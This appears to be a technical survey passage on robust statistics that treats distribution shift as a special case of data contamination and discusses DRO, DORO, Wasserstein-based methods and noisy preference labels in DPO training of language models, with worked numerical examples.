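This comparison uses the strongest of the usual adversaries. Under strong contamination, known as nasty noise in classification, the adversary inspects $n$ clean draws and replaces up to $\eta n$ of them with arbitrary points.

Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions over labelled examples $z=(x,y)$ at total variation distance $\eta$. The adversary receives $n$ draws from $Q$ and treats each as follows.

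1. It keeps the example $z$ with probability $\min\{1, P(z)/Q(z)\}$.
2. Otherwise it replaces $z$ with a new example, drawn with probability proportional to $\max\{P(z)-Q(z),0\}$. These are the examples that are more common in training than in testing.

A particular example $z$ can end up in the edited sample because the adversary kept it or because the adversary put it there. The two probabilities add up to

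$$\min\{P(z),Q(z)\} + \max\{P(z)-Q(z),0\} = P(z).$$

The adversary applies the optimal coupling of $P$ and $Q$ to each example separately, so it replaces each one with probability $\eta$, and the edited sample consists of $n$ independent draws from $P$. A learner facing the shift also receives such a sample, and the test distribution is $Q$ in both cases.

In the running example, a clean sample would contain about 500 examples from each group. The adversary keeps every A example and keeps each B example with probability $0.1/0.5$, or one in five. It replaces the other 400 or so B examples with new ones from A, which leaves about 900 from A and 100 from B.

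This adversary uses very little of its power. It never compares examples, and under covariate shift it never assigns a false label.

### Counting the edits

The only gap in the proof is that the number of edits is random. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, the adversary makes 100 edits on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000\cdot 0.01\cdot 0.99}\approx 10$. As with the coin tosses, a strict limit of 100 would often be too low, so the adversary needs a somewhat larger budget.

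Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, give a bound on how much. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{\text{number of edits}}{n} \le \left(\sqrt{\eta}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)^2.$$

For 99% confidence, this comes to 133 edits. Bahng and Zhang double the budget to 200, and the chance of needing more is below one in $10^{16}$. The relative slack shrinks as the sample grows. With a million examples, the adversary makes 10,000 edits, give or take 100.

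Suppose that, when the clean distribution is $Q$, an algorithm has a test error of at most $g(\eta)$ with probability $1-\delta$ under strong contamination at rate $\eta$. If it is trained on uncorrupted data from $P$, its test error is at most $g((1+c)\eta)$. The probability that this bound fails exceeds $\delta$ by at most the probability that the coupling requires more than $(1+c)\eta n$ edits.

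For a 1% shift, doubling the budget only changes a constant in the error. For a 30% shift, doubling is a poor choice because corrupted points could outnumber honest ones under a 60% budget. The coupling needs 3,000 edits for a 30% shift, give or take 46, so a 32% budget is plenty.

Zhu and colleagues also give a definition of the adaptive adversary that avoids the slack. The adversary's number of edits may vary from sample to sample, provided that large numbers are no more likely than under a coupling. A shift within total variation distance $\eta$ is then exactly a special case of adaptive corruption at level $\eta$.

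The argument also covers a change in the labelling rule, because it treats an example as an input together with its label. Suppose an email provider redefines spam and 1% of messages get a different label. The old training set then looks like a sample from the new distribution with 1% of its labels flipped. Importance weights don't help, because the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, but if a learner tolerates 1% corruption, its guarantee still holds.

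The two threats can also occur together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models a case in which an adversary contaminates the clean distribution, the learner samples from the contaminated distribution, and the test distribution then differs from the clean one. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so contamination of 1% followed by a shift of 2% leaves the training distribution within 3% of the test distribution. A learner that tolerates slightly more than 3% corruption therefore doesn't need to distinguish between the two causes.

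### Misspecified models

The same argument applies to model misspecification. A statistician who fits a bell curve to measurements assumes that they come from some Gaussian distribution. This is almost never exactly true, so the model is misspecified. If the true distribution $D$ is within total variation distance $\eta$ of some Gaussian $D_0$, the coupling makes the data look like draws from $D_0$ with a share of about $\eta$ replaced. According to Bahng and Zhang, misspecification was the original motivation for studying contamination. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, also counts it among the situations that strong contamination captures.

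The median, the simplest robust estimator, shows what a statistician gains from robust estimation. Suppose 99% of 10,000 measurements follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the other 1% are instrument misreadings. If the misreadings all lie $1{,}000\sigma$ above the Gaussian's mean, they shift the sample mean by about $10\sigma$. They can shift the median by only about $0.025\sigma$, because it must still lie between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the Gaussian. Ordinary sampling error adds roughly another $0.0125\sigma$.

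The coupling also shows that no other estimator can do much better. According to the University of Washington notes, two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ whose means differ by $t\sigma$, for small $t$, have a total variation distance of about $0.4t$. Means $0.025\sigma$ apart therefore give a distance of about 1%. As with the two coins, every estimator is then off by at least $0.0125\sigma$ in one of the two cases, however much data it has.

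These guarantees are for the mean of $D_0$, the Gaussian near the true distribution $D$, not the mean of $D$. The mean of $D_0$ is the right target if the extreme values are misreadings. If they are rare but genuine insurance claims, the insurer has to pay them, and an estimate that leaves them out is wrong by the amount they contribute to the mean. The two cases can produce identical data, so choosing the target requires knowledge of the subject.

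### Large shifts with honest labels

In the running example, the total variation distance is 0.4. The general guarantee for ERM under strong contamination is an excess error of at most $2\eta$, because the edits can add $\eta$ to one hypothesis's measured error and subtract $\eta$ from another's. With $\eta = 0.4$, this allows an excess error of 80%, which is worse than guessing.

A better algorithm would not restore the guarantee. An adversary with 400 edits could take a clean sample with 500 B examples and give 250 of them the wrong label. If the inputs reveal only the group, B's labels are now evenly split and the learner cannot tell which half is right. Under one of the two possible labelling rules, it must then misclassify at least half of B, which is a quarter of the test population. The actual shift is much less harmful because it leaves the labels uncorrupted, so weighted ERM could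 choose the hypothesis with a 10% error on both groups.

At a distance of 0.4, the shift is still a special case of data corruption, but that fact is no longer useful. A learner that withstood every way of replacing 40% of the sample would also withstand this shift, but no learner has a useful guarantee against all such replacements. The learner facing the shift may also have unlabelled test inputs, which strong contamination does not provide.

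A different decomposition explains why the shift does so little harm. Suppose that no example is more than $R$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so that $Q(z)\le R\,P(z)$ for every $z$, with $R>1$. Define

$$N(z) = \frac{P(z)-Q(z)/R}{1-1/R}.$$

The numerator is never negative, by the assumption on $R$, and it sums to $1-1/R$. Therefore $N$ is a probability distribution, and rearranging gives

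$$P = \frac1R\,Q + \left(1-\frac1R\right)N.$$

A training set from $P$ is a mixture of clean data from the test distribution $Q$ and "contamination" from $N$. This has the form of Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, in which a fixed share of the draws comes from a distribution that an adversary chooses. Under covariate shift, $P$ and $Q$ have the same labelling rule, and subtracting one from the other leaves that rule unchanged, so the labels in $N$ follow it too.

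In the running example, the largest ratio is 5, for group B, and

$$0.9\,A + 0.1\,B = 0.2\,(0.5\,A + 0.5\,B) + 0.8\,A.$$

On average, the 1,000 training examples contain 200 that form a sample from the test population, 100 from each group. The other 800 are surplus A examples. By this accounting, 80% of the training data is contamination, twice the figure from the coupling, because a Huber adversary can only add examples while the coupling also removes some. When more than half of a sample comes from an arbitrary source, a learner can at best produce a list of candidate answers, one of which is right. But the surplus examples in the running example are all correctly labelled, whereas a Huber adversary who controlled the labels could add 800 mislabelled A examples to the 100 correct ones.

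Zhu and colleagues prove that $Q\le R\,P$ holds exactly when one can obtain $Q$ from $P$ by deleting at most a share $1-1/R$ of the probability. A learner that knows the ratio can remove the surplus by keeping each example with probability $w(x)/R$, where $w(x)$ is its importance weight. It would keep all 100 B examples and one in nine A examples, which leaves about 200 draws from the test population. Importance weighting makes better use of the same data, with an effective sample size of about 360, because it gives the surplus less weight instead of discarding it.

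If some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the learner doesn't even need the weights. Every mistake on $Q$ falls on an example that is at least $1/R$ times as likely under $P$, so

$$L_Q(h) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ errs on }z\} \le R\sum_z P(z)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ errs on }z\} = R\,L_P(h).$$

The earlier limit of 1.2% on ERM's error, for 1,000 examples and 1,000 hypotheses, therefore becomes a limit of 6% on its test error. With 10,000 examples, the limit falls to 0.6%. It keeps falling with more data, whereas the $2\eta$ guarantee stays at 80% for any sample size. When no hypothesis is perfect, the factor $R$ makes the bound loose. For example, the hypothesis with an error of 2% on A and 30% on B has a training error of 4.8%, so the bound on its test error is 24%, while its true test error is 16%.

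### Small shifts with an unbounded ratio

A bound on the ratio always implies a bound on the distance, because deleting a share $1-1/R$ of a distribution moves it by at most that much in total variation. A bound on the distance does not imply a bound on the ratio. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the training distribution is uniform on $m$ values and the test distribution is uniform on those values and one more. The density ratio is infinite at the added value because it never occurs in training, but with $m=99$ the total variation distance is only 1%.

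Importance weighting has no valid weight for the new value, and the decomposition of $P$ doesn't exist for any finite $R$. The coupling argument still works. It treats the training set as a test sample with 1% of the examples replaced, so ERM loses at most about 2 percentage points. The argument doesn't determine how to label the new value, but it limits how much harm a wrong label can do.

The redefinition of spam has the same structure. A message with its new label never occurred in the old data, so the ratio for that labelled example is infinite, although the distance is only 0.01. In the running example, the distance is 0.4 but the ratio is only 5. Total variation distance and the density ratio therefore rank these two shifts in opposite order of severity, and each supports a useful guarantee where the other fails.

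Many shifts have features of both, and one can split them. Choose a cut-off $t$ and consider test inputs whose weight is at most $t$ separately from the rest. On the first kind, errors are at most $t$ times as frequent as in training. On the second kind, the hypothesis may always be wrong. Together,

$$L_Q(h) \le t\,L_P(h) + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[w(x)>t].$$

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* uses a similar bound for regression and illustrates it with two geometric distributions. Suppose the chance of the value $k=0,1,2,\dots$ is $0.5\cdot0.5^k$ in training and $0.4\cdot0.6^k$ in testing. The ratio of test to training probability is $0.8\cdot1.2^k$, which grows without limit. But only 0.6% of the test population has a value of 10 or more, and below 10 the ratio never exceeds 4.2. A hypothesis with 1% training error therefore has a test error of at most $4.2\cdot1\%+0.6\%=4.8\%$.

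### Shifts that move every point slightly

Some shifts are small in an obvious sense but large by both of these measures. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to recognise cancer. The hospitals use different imaging techniques, which changes every image a little.

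Suppose the brightness of a pixel follows a Gaussian, and a new scanner raises its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single pixel, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 4%, so an adversary could reproduce the shift by changing a modest fraction of the sample. For an image with 10,000 independent pixels, the means are $0.1\cdot\sqrt{10{,}000}=10$ standard deviations apart, and the total variation distance exceeds 99.9999%. Old and new images are then almost never equal under any coupling, so the adversary would have to replace practically the whole sample. Real pixels are correlated, which changes the number, but a shift that affects every image still leaves few exact matches.

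The Wasserstein distance measures such a shift by how far the points move:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb E\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where $X$ has distribution $P$ and $X'$ has distribution $Q$. Total variation distance, which minimises $\Pr[X\neq X']$ instead, charges the same price for every change, whether the point moves by a millimetre or a mile. Neither distance limits the other in general. Moving every point slightly gives a small Wasserstein distance and possibly a total variation distance of 1, while moving one point in a hundred very far does the reverse.

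A shift of this kind is still a special case of data corruption, but under a different corruption model. Blanc and Valiant describe adversaries with a cost function, which can make the cost of an edit proportional to the distance moved. Let $b$ be the permitted average movement. The adversary takes a clean sample from $Q$ and moves each point to its partner under the coupling. As before, the total cost is random. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected average movement stays within $b$, but their high-probability bound requires a limit on how far any single point can move. Without that limit, a rare, very large move could use up the entire sample's budget.

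This adversary calls for different estimators. If points move by $b$ on average, their mean moves by at most $b$, so the sample mean is reasonably safe, although a single outlier can ruin it under strong contamination. Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly optimal for squared error when the adversary's budget limits the root-mean-square movement. For example, suppose there are 10,000 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 0.01. If the adversary must add the same constant to every point, the sample mean's worst-case expected squared error is 0.0002. If the adversary can look at the whole sample and coordinate the moves, it is 0.0004, and no estimator can do better in either case.

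A similar result holds for estimating a probability density at a given point. The standard method, kernel smoothing, averages over nearby sample points. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) reports that this method achieves the best possible rate under Wasserstein contamination, where earlier upper and lower bounds had not matched. Dobriban reached the result with substantial help from GPT-5 Pro. For a one-dimensional density whose slope changes at a bounded rate, and a root-mean-square budget, contamination does not affect the rate until $b$ reaches the order of $n^{-0.7}$, or about 0.0016 for 10,000 points. Beyond that, the error grows with $b$, and the statistician should average over a wider neighbourhood.

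For a classifier, the damage depends on how many inputs lie near its decision boundary. Suppose each input keeps its label when it moves, and a share $m$ of the training population lies closer than $\gamma$ to the boundary. Any other input must move at least $\gamma$ to change its predicted class. Inputs move at most $b$ on average, so by Markov's inequality at most a share $b/\gamma$ of them moves that far. The test error therefore exceeds the training error by at most $m+b/\gamma$. With $b=0.01$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $m=1\%$, the increase is at most 3 percentage points, even if every input moves.

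Other quantities are more sensitive to this corruption. With 10,000 points and $b=0.01$, the adversary can use its whole budget to move one point by 100, which roughly doubles the variance if it was originally 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat mean estimation under Wasserstein corruption as trivial and concentrate on second moments and linear regression.

Real data may contain both outliers and small systematic errors. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an adversary with a separate budget for each. Handling both is difficult because the remedies conflict. The sample mean tolerates small movements of the data but not outliers. The standard algorithms for removing outliers assume that the remaining points have limited variance, and movements that are small on average can violate this assumption. Nietert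 and colleagues suspected that, for some important families of distributions, no efficient algorithm could achieve the optimal error.

Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, proved that efficient algorithms can handle local movements and outliers together. Local movements may inflate the variance of the whole sample, but a large subset remains well behaved, which is all that existing outlier-removal algorithms need. With one parameter adjusted, these algorithms reach an error of the same order as with outliers alone, plus $b$.

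Their result also holds for a stronger adversary, whose budget $b$ limits the average movement in each direction instead of the total distance. These two measures can differ greatly in high dimensions. Independent noise of a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 10,000 pixels moves an image a distance of about 10, but the average movement in any one direction, over enough images, is only about 0.08. The brighter scanner moves every image by 10 in the same direction, so its shift is 10 by either measure.

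### Which distribution carries the assumptions

When a distribution shift is a special case of data corruption, a guarantee against corruption also applies to the shift, under the same conditions. Robust statistics places those conditions on the clean distribution, which here is the test distribution $Q$. The training distribution $P$ may have any shape within the permitted distance of $Q$.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how strong a condition the clean distribution satisfies. If it is Gaussian, 1% corruption makes an error of about $0.0125\sigma$ in the mean unavoidable. The error is larger if the statistician knows only that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$. The University of Washington notes compare a quantity that is always 0 with one that is 0 in 99% of cases and $10\sigma$ in the other 1%. The second has a standard deviation just below $\sigma$ and a mean of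 $0.1\sigma$, and the total variation distance between the two is 1%. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least $0.05\sigma$ for one of them. Under this weaker condition, the unavoidable error is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$ instead of $\eta$, and the notes show that cutting off the extreme values at both ends and averaging the rest achieves an error of this order.

Domain adaptation usually places its conditions on the training distribution $P$. Iterative Chow Filtering, for example, assumes well-behaved training inputs but nothing about the test inputs, because it can abstain. A robust learner answers every test input and allows $P$ to be odd, but it needs a test distribution $Q$ that is well-behaved and close to $P$.

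Whether to place conditions on $P$ or on $Q$ depends on which population the learner knows something about. A hospital adopting a model trained elsewhere may be able to inspect the original training data but know little about its own future patients, so conditions on $P$ suit it better. A laboratory whose instrument sometimes misreads may have good physical reasons to expect Gaussian measurements when the instrument works, but no idea what it produces when it fails, so conditions on $Q$ suit it better. The laboratory cannot fully verify its condition because it never sees a clean sample. At best, it can check that its data lie within the permitted distance of some distribution that satisfies the condition.

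## Why methods for distribution shift fail on corrupted data

A learner that has no test inputs, and therefore no importance weights, can use distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to prepare for a set of possible test distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this set the ambiguity set. It contains the distributions that agree with what the learner knows. Let $\hat P$ be the training sample, $\mathcal U(\hat P)$ the ambiguity set around it, and $\ell(h,z)$ the loss of hypothesis $h$ on example $z$. DRO chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case loss:

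$$\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U(\hat P)} \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(h,z)].$$

In the running example, suppose the learner knows each example's group but not the group proportions in the test population. The ambiguity set then contains every mixture of A and B, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the higher error. This version is called Group DRO. Of the two earlier hypotheses, the uneven one errs on 2% of A and 30% of B, and the even one errs on 10% of each. Their worst-case error rates are 30% and 10%, so Group DRO selects the even one, which is also the better choice for the actual test population.

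Blanchet and colleagues write robust estimators for contaminated samples in almost the same form, but with a second minimum in place of the maximum:

$$\min_{h\in H}\ \min_{Q\in\,\mathcal R(\hat P)} \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(h,z)].$$

Here $\mathcal R(\hat P)$ is a rectification set, which contains distributions that the data might have had before contamination. Because contamination happens before the learner chooses a hypothesis, the learner can look for a version of the data in which the corrupted points carry little weight.

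The median is an example of such an estimator. To estimate a typical value $\theta$ from points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, we choose both $\theta$ and positive weights $w_i$ to minimise $\sum_i w_i(\theta-x_i)^2$, subject to $\sum_i 1/w_i = n^2$. For a fixed $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to $|\theta-x_i|$. Substituting them turns the objective into the square of the average distance $\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-x_i|$, which the median minimises. A point 1,000 units from $\theta$ gets a thousandth of the weight of a point one unit away, whereas the sample mean gives them equal weight.

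The min-min estimator of a mean is also statistically optimal in high dimensions if the rectification set is suitable and the clean data have light tails. But min-min problems are usually non-convex, so finding the minimum can be hard.

### The same reweightings, used in opposite directions

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, use one family of sets for both purposes. For $n$ examples and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the set contains every weighting of the examples in which the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds $1/(\gamma n)$.

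Maximising the loss over this set with $\gamma=\alpha$ gives the average loss on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Minimising it with $\gamma=1-\eta$ drops the $\eta n$ examples with the highest loss and averages the rest. The examples that fit worst therefore get $1/\alpha$ times their usual weight when maximising and no weight when minimising.

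CVaR can protect a group even when we don't know who belongs to it. Group B makes up 10% of the training sample, so its average loss can't exceed the average loss over the worst 10% of examples. But corrupted examples also tend to have high losses. Suppose 1% of the examples are corrupted and each have a loss of 100, while the rest each have a loss of 1.

| Objective | Value | Share from corrupted examples |
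|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.99 | 50% |
| Average over the worst 10% (CVaR) | 10.9 | 92% |
| $\chi^2$-DRO, set to protect groups of 10% | 90.6 | 99.9% |
| Average after dropping the worst 1% | 1 | 0% |

The worst 10% consists of all the corrupted examples and nine times as many clean ones, so its average is $0.1\cdot100+0.9\cdot1=10.9$. Halving the loss on the corrupted examples would lower this objective by 5, while fitting every clean example perfectly would lower it by only 0.9. The $\chi^2$-DRO variant is even more sensitive, because it limits the variance of the weights instead of their maximum. Its worst case puts 91% of the total weight on the corrupted 1% of examples.

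Importance weighting is vulnerable too, even though its weights don't depend on the losses. In the running example, each B example has a weight of 5 and the total weight is 1,000. Flipping the labels of 10 of these B examples corrupts 1% of the data but 5% of the total weight, so a perfect hypothesis has a measured weighted error of 5%.

Changing which hypothesis the learner selects takes fewer flipped labels under weighted ERM than under ordinary ERM. On clean data, the uneven hypothesis has a weighted error of 16% and the even one 10%. An adversary can flip the labels of seven B examples that only the even hypothesis classifies correctly. The measured error then falls to 12.5% for the uneven hypothesis and rises to 13.5% for the even one, so weighted ERM selects the uneven hypothesis. Each flip changes the difference between the two errors by one percentage point, compared with 0.2 points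 in ordinary ERM, where overturning a lead of similar size would take 27 flips.

### DORO

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this weakness on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained small neural networks on 5,049 examples with ERM, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO. Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training.

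The team then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were gone. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO got much worse. The removal step may have discarded some uncorrupted but difficult examples, so the label-flipping result is stronger evidence that corruption causes the problem.

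Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), puts a minimum around the DRO objective. It assumes Huber contamination at rate $\eta$ and processes each small batch of training examples as follows.

1. It computes the loss of every example in the batch and sorts the losses.
2. It ignores the share $\eta$ with the highest losses.
3. It computes the DRO objective on the rest and updates the model to lower it.

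In the example with losses of 100 and 1, this removes the corrupted examples and leaves a CVaR of 1. DORO repeats the selection in every batch, so an example it drops early in training can be included again later.

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs, and the CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

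| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain DRO in every comparison, but the confidence intervals overlap for both methods on CivilComments and for $\chi^2$-DRO on CelebA. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across training epochs fell from 11.5 percentage points to 4.0.

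These results depend on group labels. The training algorithm doesn't use them, but the researchers used them on validation data to select the best model and settings. None of the selection strategies they tried without group labels was satisfactory.

The theoretical guarantee is weak for small groups. If the average squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, Zhai and colleagues bound the loss of the worst group by the larger of two numbers: three times the DORO objective, and

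$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. For a group of 10% and a contamination rate of 1%, the second number is about $3.0\sigma$. The assumption on the squared loss already implies that no such group can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha\approx3.2\sigma$, so the guarantee adds almost nothing. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, the number falls to $0.95\sigma$ and the guarantee becomes useful.

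Later work extends the same design. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's trimming to a Bayesian form of DRO to handle outliers. Kim and colleagues apply trimming to survival analysis, which predicts how long patients live. In the standard Cox model, a patient's contribution to the loss depends on everyone still under observation when that patient dies, so removing one patient changes the losses of others. Sorting the losses once is therefore not enough, and Kim and colleagues instead alternate between adjusting the trimmed weights, the worst-case weights and the model. This substantially improved results for the worst group on two survival benchmarks.

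### Widening the ambiguity set

A learner can also keep the min-max form and make the ambiguity set large enough to cover the corruption. Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022) analyse this approach in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*. Suppose the training and test distributions are within distances $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, respectively, of the clean distribution. DRO with a radius of $\delta_1+\delta_2$ around the training distribution then covers every possible test distribution. It returns a hypothesis whose worst-case test loss is at most the lowest worst-case loss achievable over a ball of radius $2\delta_1+\delta_2$ around the clean distribution.

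This works well if corruption and shift both move each input by a small amount. If each moves an input by at most 0.1, the learner uses a radius of 0.2 and does at least as well as the best hypothesis does against movements of 0.3. A linear classifier with a wide margin can tolerate movements of that size.

The guarantee is much less useful with total variation distance. If the loss is unbounded, an adversary who can replace any 1% of the distribution can make the worst-case average loss infinite for every hypothesis. With the zero-one loss, the adversary can add one percentage point to every hypothesis's error, capped at 100%, so DRO ranks the hypotheses as ERM does. Awasthi and colleagues add a procedure that removes outliers when they allow both small movements and total variation corruption in the training data for linear classifiers.

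*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) restricts the ambiguity set instead. The set contains the distributions that satisfy a condition on their spread and can be reached from the corrupted sample by replacing a share $\eta$ of the points and moving the rest by at most $b$ on average. The spread condition prevents the worst case from putting much weight on very distant points. The method targets the clean distribution, so $b$ here describes small errors in the training data.

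Nietert and colleagues tested standard Wasserstein DRO and their new method on a regression problem with 10% outliers. They multiplied the outliers' inputs by a factor $C$ and their outputs by $-C^2$, so that these points lie on a line with $-C$ times the true slope. They chose this corruption so that the error of standard Wasserstein DRO would grow without limit as $C$ increases. With $C=8$, the new method had low error as long as its assumed contamination rate was at least the true rate.

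For clean data in $d$ dimensions with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each direction, the excess error is of order $b+\sqrt{d\eta}$ times the maximum slope of the best hypothesis's loss. With 100 dimensions and 1% outliers ($\eta = 0.01$), $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 1. If the loss depends on only one linear combination of the features, the corresponding term is 0.1. Nietert and colleagues prove that the general rate is the best possible over a broad family of losses.

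*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that this ambiguity set suits outliers in the test data better than outliers in the training data. As $b$ shrinks to zero, the inner maximum approaches a form of CVaR, which drops the points that fit best and keeps the outliers. The paper also criticises DORO because its algorithm has no error bound and its theory doesn't yield the standard guarantees of robust statistics when there is no shift. It proposes that any combined method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there is no corruption.

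Its own method passes both by keeping the two threats separate: corruption of a share $\eta$ of the sample, and a shift that moves the test inputs by at most $b$ on average. For a linear predictor $w\cdot x$ whose loss changes by at most $\zeta$ per unit of prediction, moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the loss by at most $\zeta\|w\|t$. The shift can therefore add at most $b\zeta\|w\|$ to the average loss, and for common losses such as the logistic loss this bound is exact:

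$$\max_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le b}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(w,z)] = \mathbb E_P[\ell(w,z)] + b\,\zeta\,\|w\|.$$

The maximum has become a penalty on large coefficients that doesn't depend on the data. The algorithm still has to minimise an average loss over the clean distribution $P$ given a corrupted sample, which it does by repeatedly computing robust estimates of means. If the inputs have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the error is of order $\sigma\zeta\|w^*\|\sqrt\eta$, where $w^*$ is the best predictor. This error depends on the number of dimensions only through $\|w^*\|$. The result covers linear predictors with convex losses and shifts that move the inputs slightly, so it doesn't cover the change in group proportions in the running example.

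### Hard examples and corrupted examples

Trimming assumes that corrupted examples have the highest losses, but a model that has learned mostly from group A may fit honest B examples as badly as corrupted ones. In the running example, trimming 10% of the sample could remove all of group B. Losses alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases, because an honest minority that follows a different rule can produce the same data as an adversary who has relabelled 10% of the examples. Several recent methods therefore use additional data.

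Wang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling*, assume a small clean sample from the target population and a large contaminated one from elsewhere. They use records from other aircraft to predict hard landings of the Airbus A380, for which few data exist. A standard subsampling method selects points from the large dataset with probability roughly proportional to their distance from the regression line. This reduces variance when the data are clean, but it selects many outliers when the data are contaminated. In a simulation, it did worse than selecting points at random, and worse even than using only the small clean sample.

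Wang and colleagues instead fit a model to the clean sample and keep the outside points that lie close to it. This first model is imprecise when there are few clean examples, so they combine the method with random sampling that favours points with informative inputs.

Sometimes whole datasets are unreliable. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner with many labelled sources and an unlabelled target sample. Most sources differ from the target only in how often each label occurs, but a share $\eta$ of them may differ in any way. The learner checks how well each source can reproduce the target's inputs after its label frequencies are adjusted, and gives zero weight to sources that stand out from the others. The outlier sources add an error of order $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per source. This error shrinks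 as $n$ grows, whereas the error from a fixed share of corrupted examples in a single sample generally does not shrink as the sample grows.

Other corrupted examples don't stand out at all. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) tests contamination that lies within the normal range of the data. Without contamination, all the methods had a mean squared error of about 0.15 on clean test data. At a contamination rate of 60%, the error was about 0.76 for ordinary regression and almost the same for regression with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of points far from the fitted line. A method that matched the distribution of the contaminated data had an error of 0.98. The paper's own method combines an imperfect score of how suspicious each example is with an audit of some examples. Its largest gains, up to 39%, came at contamination rates between 20%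 and 40%.

An audited sample can help even if it comes from a somewhat different population. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) proves that its guarantees for learning from a noisily labelled sample and a smaller audited one still hold under covariate shift between the two. The guarantees require both samples to cover the same range of inputs and to have the same labelling rule and error rates.

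### Preference tuning of language models

The same conflict arises when developers train language models on human preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model $\pi$ to make the preferred response $y^+$ more likely and the rejected one $y^-$ less likely, relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where

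$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

is the model's margin in favour of the recorded preference and $\beta$ is a constant.

Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 4, but 1% of the recorded preferences are reversed. A correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.018, and a mislabelled pair has a loss of 4.018. The mislabelled pairs account for 69% of the average loss over all pairs, and for 96% of the average loss over the 10% of pairs with the highest loss.

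*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses DRO to prepare for new kinds of prompts. Its version of DPO minimises the worst loss over all prompt distributions within a given total variation distance of the training distribution. If each prompt appears in only one pair, the worst-case distribution moves weight from the pairs the model fits best to those it fits worst, including the mislabelled ones. *TPO* (2026) treats noisy feedback as another shift to prepare for, combining worst cases over groups of users, prompts within each group, and preferences for each prompt.

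Methods for corrupted preferences try to reduce the influence of the bad pairs instead. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which itself addresses shifts in preferences, lists work on corrupted preference data as a separate line of research. DORO's trimming would fit here too, and would remove the mislabelled 1% in the example above. If labels flip at random with a known probability $q<1/2$, the learner can also correct the loss without identifying any bad pair, by using

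$$\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(\text{recorded label}) - q\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2q}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. The correction fails if an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

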